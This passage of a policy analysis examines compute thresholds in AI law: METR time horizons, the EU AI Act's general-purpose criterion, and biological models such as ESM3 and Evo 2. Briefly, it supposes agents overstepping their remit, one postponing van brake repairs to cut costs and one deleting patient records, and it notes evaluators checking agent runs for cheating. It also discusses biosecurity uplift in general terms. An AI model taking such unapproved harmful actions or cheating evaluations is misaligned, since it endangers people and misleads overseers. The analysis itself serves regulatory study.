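A model below a threshold could therefore perform like one above it, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes as a threat to the whole approach. The paper adds that gains from extra inference tend to level off, so a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount. Adding inference to the legal total would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

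All these changes help capabilities spread, and the lag between closed and open-weight models is one measure of how fast. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying to train it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the gap at six to seven months.

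The lag is only indirect evidence about training compute, since a developer can catch up by using as much compute as the leader did. It does show how soon others can get a capability from a model they didn't train. They can also run that model without the monitoring and approval steps that a closed developer builds into its own service.

### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether models can work through long tasks unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The researchers first pay skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts at each task. Where they have no reliable times, they use experts' estimates or times from their own checks of the tasks.

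Next they connect a model to a scaffold, and the resulting agent tries each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to the successes and failures. It can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of succeeding. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

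| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one working week |

The two Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

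The individual values are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to challenge the model. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, and the November update added longer ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all off by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

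Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses another machine-learning benchmark and estimates about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, more than six times METR's. When METR (2026) enlarged its own task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

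METR's chart plots the horizon against each model's release date, so it doesn't directly show how much of the growth comes from compute, but growth rates allow a rough comparison. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, puts growth in the horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, then in the time it took to double, the horizon grew about 1.7-fold before 2024 and about 3.2-fold afterwards.

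These ratios show how unstable the relationship with compute is. A regulator who had used the pre-2024 ratio to choose a threshold would have underestimated later models. The ratios don't measure the effect of compute, because two quantities can grow together without one causing the other. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year.

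METR's tasks also differ from most work in that they come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Agents do worse when people judge the whole result. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent will notice when its instructions are mistaken or when it should stop.

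### One model in different setups

METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. People often read it as the length of time an agent can work alone, which METR explicitly rejects. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a one-week horizon might run for an hour or for a month, depending on what its user asks for and when it has to check in.

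The result also depends on the setup. METR's researchers choose a scaffold for each model, try it on a small set of practice tasks, and fix problems that would make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. The published figure therefore describes a model with a particular scaffold and inference budget, and someone can change both without further training.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a model's score can depend on the test setup, even when its training compute is the same. In November 2026 it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

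Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A regulator who saw only that setup's results would rank Astra as the weaker model. Neither comparison shows which feature of the adapted setup helped, and that setup may have allowed more inference as well as better software. But one model's score differed by almost 30 points between setups, which is more than the difference between the two companies' models on the standard setup.

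*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests an earlier model without its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a working week on METR's tests. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other would give a falsely precise ratio. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's 2024 expectation that techniques added after pre-training would bring only limited gains.

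### Which parts of agency go with training compute

Training compute is most informative about an agent's competence at long tasks. Larger training runs have generally produced models that can keep track of more steps and recover from more mistakes. This competence is closest to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity, the ability to break an aim into subgoals and balance them. A very large training run is therefore some evidence that a model could sustain a harmful course of action over many steps. A small run is weaker evidence that it could not, because better methods, distillation and extra compute at inference can all produce the same competence with less training compute.

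Training compute is almost no guide to what an agent has permission to do. Suppose a hospital uses one model in two ways. In the first, it drafts letters that a doctor reads before sending. In the second, it can send letters, change appointments and edit patient records overnight with nobody checking. The second system has far more autonomy and power to change its surroundings, but its training compute is the same. A much smaller model with the same access could also delete the records, and might do so more often because it makes more mistakes.

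It is uncertain whether more capable models do more or less harm overall. Heim and Koessler note that such models may fail less often because they are more accurate and harder to trick, but their failures may do more harm because people rely on them more. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. For agents, the answer depends partly on whether users remove approval steps when agents perform better.

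A compute threshold can still lead a developer to examine a model's agency if the duties it triggers require that. Developers of models above the EU threshold have to test them and assess systemic risks, including loss of control. They can try a model with various tools and permissions, but they can't test every scaffold that customers will build after release. Users' habits of approving an agent's actions also change without any new training of the model, as Anthropic's data on Claude Code showed.

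## The general-purpose category and how generality is tested

The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose AI models. Other models stay out of the systemic-risk tier however much compute they took to train. The AI Act describes generality in words, without a number. The European Commission has since added a separate training-compute threshold for generality and a condition on the kind of output a model can produce.

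### The definition in Article 3(63)

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. This worked better for a program that ranked job applicants than for a chatbot that could draft a contract, explain a diagnosis and write code. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The final Act has a separate category for general-purpose models.

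Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, expressly includes models that learn from large amounts of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data, such as the next word. Most language models learn this way, but the definition doesn't exclude other methods. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, when two tasks are distinct, or how well the model must perform them.

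The requirement that a model can be built into other systems excludes very little, because even a narrow model can go into many products. A speech transcriber, for example, could be used in a phone, a call centre and a courtroom. But the requirement does explain why providers must give documentation to companies that build products on their models, since those companies need to know what the model can and cannot do. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

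The definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company's researchers could therefore run an unreleased model as an agent with access to the company's servers, and the model would remain outside the category. The European Commission limits this exclusion by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

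### The Commission's criterion

The Act's recitals, which help to interpret its articles, give a rough indicator of generality. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example. Neither recital defines "a large amount of data".

In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it took more than 10^22 FLOP to train and could generate text or images. Its working paper, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), replaced parameters and data with training compute, which reflects both. The AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably and wanted a test that small companies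 could easily apply.

The final guidelines, published in July 2025, raised the figure to 10^23 FLOP and changed the list of outputs. A model now meets the criterion if it exceeds that figure and can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. For this test, a developer counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. It can leave out compute used to generate synthetic data, although that compute counts towards the 10^25 threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, also records that the rebuttable presumption became a softer "indicative criterion".

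The European Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the lower figure only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. This is a reason to spare such groups the duties, but it has little to do with how general their models were.

By the 6 × P × D formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The Commission supports the higher figure with eight unnamed models of roughly that size, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below 10^23 because it trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while the smallest exceeds it with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Recital 98 suggests the opposite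 classification for the smallest model, and also for the largest if 3.3 trillion tokens counts as a large amount of data.

The floor is low compared with the systemic-risk tier. A run of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of chip costs. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A few months earlier, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25.

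The Commission chose language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output, the Commission thinks, gives models such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission included those that work from text because they can produce many kinds of images and video for many purposes.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(63) means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission does not appear to have revised the criterion in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives 10^23 as the threshold. The update dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but both are probably mistakes, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

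### Exceptions in both directions

In exceptional cases, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that does not meet it is general-purpose because it can do a wide range. The guidelines give nine examples of out-of-scope models.

| What the model does | Training compute | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? |
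|---|---|---|
| Generates text, but cannot do a wide range of tasks competently | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates text |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates speech |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates images |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates images |
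| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output |
| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, sung lyrics are speech |
| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, it generates speech |

Six of the nine meet the criterion, and the Commission excludes them only by looking at what they can do. The Commission presumably picked awkward cases, so the ratio isn't an error rate. But these cases do show that the criterion alone isn't enough to establish generality. For example, a song generator and a chatbot both produce words, so somebody still has to judge whether making songs to order is a narrow set of tasks.

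The two image restorers shouldn't meet the criterion, since they don't turn text into images. The Commission's mistake doesn't affect the result and is probably left over from the working paper, whose version of the criterion covered any model that could generate images.

The guidelines contain no example of a model that qualifies despite missing the criterion. A small distilled model is a likely candidate. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens generated by a much larger model takes only 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the smaller model might still be able to translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code. Its developer would have to notice that the exception applied.

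The working paper also described a model trained only on code, with 10^23 FLOP, and suggested that the provider could rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example and state that text includes code, but they leave open whether a model that only writes code is general-purpose. This matters for agents because code can operate almost anything with a computer in it.

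### Testing abilities instead

The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure generality directly. It starts with 14 cognitive abilities, based on research into human and artificial intelligence. To limit the work for developers, it reduces these to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

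Evaluators rate how much of an ability each test question demands, compare the model's results with human performance, and combine the scores for the four domains into one. How they combine the scores can determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 0.7, its geometric mean about 0.52 and its harmonic mean 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model would qualify under the first two means but not under the harmonic mean, which a weak domain lowers most. Burden and colleagues compare these options but do not prescribe one or set a pass mark.

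This approach would probably exclude the speech transcriber without needing an exception, because a transcriber would do badly at reasoning. It would also take developers more work than the multiplication used to estimate training compute. It would measure little about agency, since none of the four domains is about taking actions. Burden and colleagues argue that components outside the model can affect how general it is, but they leave open how far regulators should count them.

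### Language without action

In practice, the Commission's criterion tracks how varied a model's output can be, mainly through language, and uses a compute floor to exclude small models. It does not measure what the model does without a person. It therefore covers a large chat model with no tools, even if a person has to carry out everything the model suggests, but not a superhuman game-playing agent that may pursue a goal over hundreds of moves without human approval.

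Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise score AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy but below it for generality. Lawmakers who used a generality test to identify the more autonomous system would pick ChatGPT-3.5 instead of AlphaGo.

The criterion covers the models inside most of today's AI agents because those agents act through language, for example by writing a command to run a program or send a payment. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. It concludes that the existing definitions are sufficient and that agents need no category of their own.

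That is a fair conclusion for agents built on language models. It is weaker for an agent that outputs motor commands, trades or network settings. Such an agent would still be an AI system under the Act, but the Act imposes no duties for most AI systems unless they have a listed use or interact with people. A robot controller that could cook, clean and repair bicycles would be harder to classify. It would fail the criterion because it produces no words, but it might still fit Article 3(63) itself because it can do many distinct tasks.

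Even when the category covers the model behind an agent, the basic duties are the same as for a model behind a chatbot. Documentation may help the company building the agent choose sensible permissions, but a copyright policy and a summary of training data don't stop the agent from deleting the wrong files.

### The argument from unforeseeable uses

The best defence of the category is that legislators can list some uses in advance, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not everything people will do with a model that handles almost any text. If duties began only with a listed use, they would also fall mainly on the company that builds the final product, which may know little about the underlying model.

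Generality is a good reason to impose the information duties, because the more varied a model's uses are, the more companies depend on its provider to explain its limits. The test can be crude, since covering a harmless model by mistake only creates some paperwork.

The claim that no list of uses can cover such models is weaker. Mayer Brown reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude the high-risk uses. A list can therefore cover some very general systems. But a provider may be able to avoid the classification by excluding those uses, and the rule doesn't cover harmful uses that aren't on the list, so the claim still holds for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

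A bigger problem for agency-related risk is that an agent with one narrow job can also surprise people. Suppose a delivery company gives an agent the sole task of cutting costs. Everyone knows its purpose, but nobody may expect it to postpone the brake repairs on the company's vans. The uncertainty comes from the range of actions open to the agent, and counting the tasks its model can do doesn't measure that range.

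### The gate to the systemic-risk tier

Only general-purpose models can enter the EU's upper tier, because Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to their high-impact capabilities. They can enter it by exceeding 10^25 FLOP or by a Commission decision on other grounds under Annex XIII.

The provider of a weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP would therefore have none of the tier's duties, such as notifying the Commission, assessing loss of control or reporting serious incidents. This is sensible for a weather model, but less obviously so for a protein-design model such as ESM3 or an agent trained to control a power grid.

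Suppose a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model to find and exploit security holes, and it could do nothing else well. It would write code, so it would meet the indicative criterion. The provider could still argue that the model's tasks are too narrow for it to be general-purpose. If that argument succeeded, the provider would owe none of the safety duties, even though the model would be no less dangerous for being narrow. The code-only example in the working paper would have supported this argument, and it's uncertain how the Commission would respond now that the example is gone.

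The EU considers a model's autonomy once the model qualifies as general-purpose. The European Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII, and providers of models with systemic risk have to consider autonomous capabilities when they manage risks. Neither provision applies to models outside the general-purpose category, however independently they act.

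Whether a model counts as general-purpose has had practical consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risks or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). If an agent's model were not general-purpose, regulators would have to rely on the Act's rules for AI systems or on other law.

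## Separate thresholds for models trained on biological sequences

The EU's systemic-risk tier excludes narrow models, but US federal policy once singled out models in one narrow field. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn from them much as a language model learns from text, by predicting letters that are missing or come next. Researchers use such models to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins, such as those used in medicines. The fear is that somebody could use the same models to make a disease or toxin more dangerous.

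### Why biology got a lower threshold

The order doesn't explain the figure, but the size of the models suggests a reason. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covers nearly a hundred of them. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly as much as the text model GPT-3 three years earlier. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold. A single threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of these models, and lowering it to 10^23 would have covered many ordinary language models as well. The order avoided both problems by adding a condition about training data to the lower threshold.

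Companies had to report to the government on their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it behave dangerously (Federal Register, 2023).

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters, broad training data and uses across many contexts. Few biological models fit that description. Yet the threshold covered "any model" with enough compute and the right data, so the drafters presumably meant to include biological models. Both thresholds were interim measures until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions.

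The duty also fell only on companies, whereas a parallel duty to report large computing clusters covered individuals and other organisations too. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 publicly documented biological models and found that universities develop most of them. As worded, the order might therefore have missed a university's model far above the threshold.

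### What "primarily" left open

The order didn't define "primarily". The natural reading is that more than half of the training data must be biological, but that share could be measured in stored data or in tokens the model processes. The two measures differ if the developer repeats some of the data. It was also unclear whether a protein's three-dimensional structure counted as sequence data.

The larger gap was for models trained on a mixture of text and biological data. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and genetic databases. The lower threshold probably didn't cover it because most of its data was text.

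A language model trained with 10^25 operations typically processes around 10 trillion tokens. The main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. If these average 200 letters each, they come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a seventh of the model's training data. A developer could therefore have included all of these sequences without having to report the model under either threshold. Such a model might match or exceed a smaller, purely biological model that its developer had to report.

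### The numbers for ESM3 and Evo 2

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. It works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together, so a user can specify part of a protein and have the model fill in the rest. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao et al., 2024) puts the training compute of ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) gives the same figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the only one the public can download.

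The 6 × P × D formula shows that this must be a mistake. To reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, the large model would need about 1.8 trillion tokens, or a little over two passes through its 771 billion unique tokens. The small, open model would need about 127 trillion tokens, or 165 passes. It actually trained on about 320 billion tokens, which gives 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about a four-hundredth of the figure Qureshi and colleagues use.

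Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, is larger and more open. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the release of its parameters, code and training data in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The table compares both families with a newer protein model, ESMC 6B, using parameter and token counts from Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*. That page lists the same compute total for three ESMC models of very different sizes, so the table uses compute calculated with the formula instead.

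| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 | Open to download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | 0.32 trillion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 0.03 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | No |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Evo 2 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 | Yes |
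| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 | Yes |

The smaller Evo 2 model falls just short of the 10^23 threshold when its compute is calculated from its actual 6.5 billion parameters, though the rounded 7 billion in its name would put it just over. The larger model, Evo 2 40B, is well above the threshold, but its developers announced it in February 2025, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, after the order had been revoked. Its training compute was about a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a fortieth of the threshold in the state laws.

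### How well compute works in biology

More compute improves biological models. Hayes and colleagues found that larger versions of ESM3 were better at difficult design requests and improved more when trained further on them. But better data and methods can make up for smaller size here too. Biohub reports that its ESMC model with 600 million parameters rivals an earlier model with 3 billion and approaches one with 15 billion.

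Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't appear to be the main bottleneck for biological models, and may matter even less for abilities that people could misuse. Data quality and availability seem to matter more. Epoch AI also found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A compute threshold therefore tends to select protein language models, whether or not they are the most dangerous type.

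A compute threshold can't distinguish a model trained on the genomes of human viruses from one trained without them. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, and found in tests that it performed poorly on human viruses as a result. Including those genomes would have barely changed the compute total. The researchers also warn that further training might undo the precaution, which is a particular concern for a model that anybody can download.

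### What came after the order

No later US law or bill appears to set a separate compute threshold for biological models. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois are the same whatever the training data, so they don't cover any of the models in the table.

The bills in Congress mostly address the risk in other ways. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, from January 2026, which would require companies that sell synthetic genes to screen their orders and customers. Legis1 lists four other bills, on synthesis standards, biodefence assessments, biological data standards and support for innovation.

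Screening applies when a design is turned into a physical object, so it covers orders regardless of how much compute the design software used or whether the customer used AI. But it depends on recognising a dangerous order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current tools could miss some sequences designed by AI.

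In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) proposed an approach closer to the old threshold, which would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the authority to define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society. Pannu also recommended targeted controls on biological data, which fits the evidence that data is the scarcer input. An agency could revise its definition as the evidence changed, but developers would find the definition harder to predict than a numerical threshold.

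### Why ESM3 escapes the EU Act

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the EU Act should cover ESM3 but currently doesn't. They say ESM3 was trained with enough compute to meet the Commission's general-purpose criterion, but it generates proteins. If "language" in the criterion means human language, ESM3 isn't general-purpose and can't enter the systemic-risk tier. Its provider then has no duty under the Act to assess whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

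This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Its recitals mention biological weapons as a possible systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which guides the Commission's designation decisions, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves unclear whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and label a protein's function, which a legislator might not consider distinct tasks, though a biologist might.

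Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, makes a similar case about the largest ESM3 model, gives the right compute figure, and suggests that the Commission could treat protein sequences as a language. The guidelines don't say that the language must be human. But the Commission chose language because training on it gives a model a wide range of abilities, and training on amino acid sequences doesn't. Hopkins's other suggestion, to use the guidelines' exception for general-purpose models that don't meet the criterion, is more convincing. The Commission could explain when a biological model qualifies for that exception.

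With the corrected compute figure, the open version of ESM3, which Qureshi and colleagues examined, fails both the compute and language parts of the criterion. The largest version fails only the language part, but it is available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety. The version closer to meeting the criterion is therefore harder to misuse. Evo 2 40B and ESMC 6B would be better examples because both are openly available and were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

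### Four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to classify ESM3 as general-purpose, then designate it as a systemic risk despite its compute total. This requires no new legislation, and the Act's definition doesn't mention compute, so it could apply to the open version too. However, to designate a small protein model, the Commission would also have to show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

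The second remedy is to revise the guidelines by dropping the language condition, adding an exception to it, or recognising generality within a specialised field. Dropping the condition would bring in the largest ESM3 model but not the open one, which used too little compute. It might also bring in weather models and game-playing programs. A test for generality within a field would be more precise, but someone would have to decide how broad a field is.

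Parliament and the Council could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be slow, but it is the only one of the four remedies that removes the underlying problem, and it would work equally well for a narrow hacking model. The last remedy is to use other EU law, for example by adding biological models to the list of goods that need an export licence or by requiring risk assessments in the proposed Biotech Act. Export controls would do little about misuse inside the EU.

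Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term step and would combine it with new guidelines.

### The dispute over real uplift

Separate thresholds assume that biological models add noticeably to the danger. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool improves somebody's chances of causing harm. According to Qureshi and colleagues' summary of the debate, Peppin and colleagues (2025) think that current biological tools are capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, and that few sound methods exist for assessing it. Cassidy Nelson, Richard Moulange and others see a more serious risk. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, suggests that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

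Much of the disagreement is about how much it matters if a model can help with only some of the steps an attack requires. Peppin and colleagues, in this account, expect a tool to matter only if it changes the outcome by itself. Sandberg and Nelson argue that the effects of making several steps easier can add up.

Suppose a plan has seven steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is one in ten million. Doubling the chance at four of the steps makes success 16 times as likely, but still less than two in a million. Someone worried about many potential attackers will notice the sixteenfold increase, while a sceptic will point to the steps that remain difficult.

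Qureshi and colleagues judge from ESM3's documentation, not from experiments, that the model could help with four of seven steps. They acknowledge that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. Better evidence is scarce partly because few developers look for it. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were large general-purpose language models. A reporting duty like the one in the order would produce some of the missing evidence.

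### A threshold for a hazardous domain

The 10^23 figure on its own is a weak indicator of danger, since a language model trained with that much compute is unremarkable today. The order relied mainly on the condition about biological data, which was a proxy for the hazard of the domain. The compute threshold served mostly to exempt small projects. The order could therefore cover a capable biological model whether or not it was good at anything else, which the EU's general-purpose category can't do.

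The order's threshold for biological models did not depend on a model's agency. ESM3 and Evo 2 complete or extend a sequence when a user asks, and people decide what to do with the result. The order's drafters feared that such models would be misused, or perhaps lead to a laboratory accident. Companies did have to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself, but that requirement did not affect which models were covered.

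Epoch AI's survey includes newer research agents that can use biological models as tools. Suppose such an agent runs on a general language model, uses a protein model to generate designs, and sends the ones it selects to an automated laboratory overnight. The old threshold would have counted the operations used to train the protein model, and the total would have been the same if a scientist had approved every design.

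## Annex XIII and the designation of systemic-risk models on grounds other than compute

Executive Order 14110 dealt with biological models by adding a second compute threshold. The EU's AI Act is more flexible, because it lets the European Commission place individual general-purpose models in the systemic-risk tier even if they fall below its main compute threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for these decisions. One of them includes the model's level of autonomy, so this is the clearest point at which agency can help put a model into the tier.

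The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The word "impact" might cover a model with mediocre capabilities that much of the economy relies on.

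Recital 111 helps to explain why legislators wanted the second route. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, compute is only one of several approximations of capability, and a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after companies start using it.

### What each criterion tracks

The Commission must take all seven criteria into account in what the recital calls an "overall assessment". The Act does not assign them weights. Criterion (e) covers more than one property, so the table splits it in two.

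| Criterion | What the Commission considers | What this mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Capability |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Capability |
| (c) | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Capability |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Generality, and sometimes a hazardous domain |
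| (e), first part | Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training and how well it learns new ones | Capability and generality |
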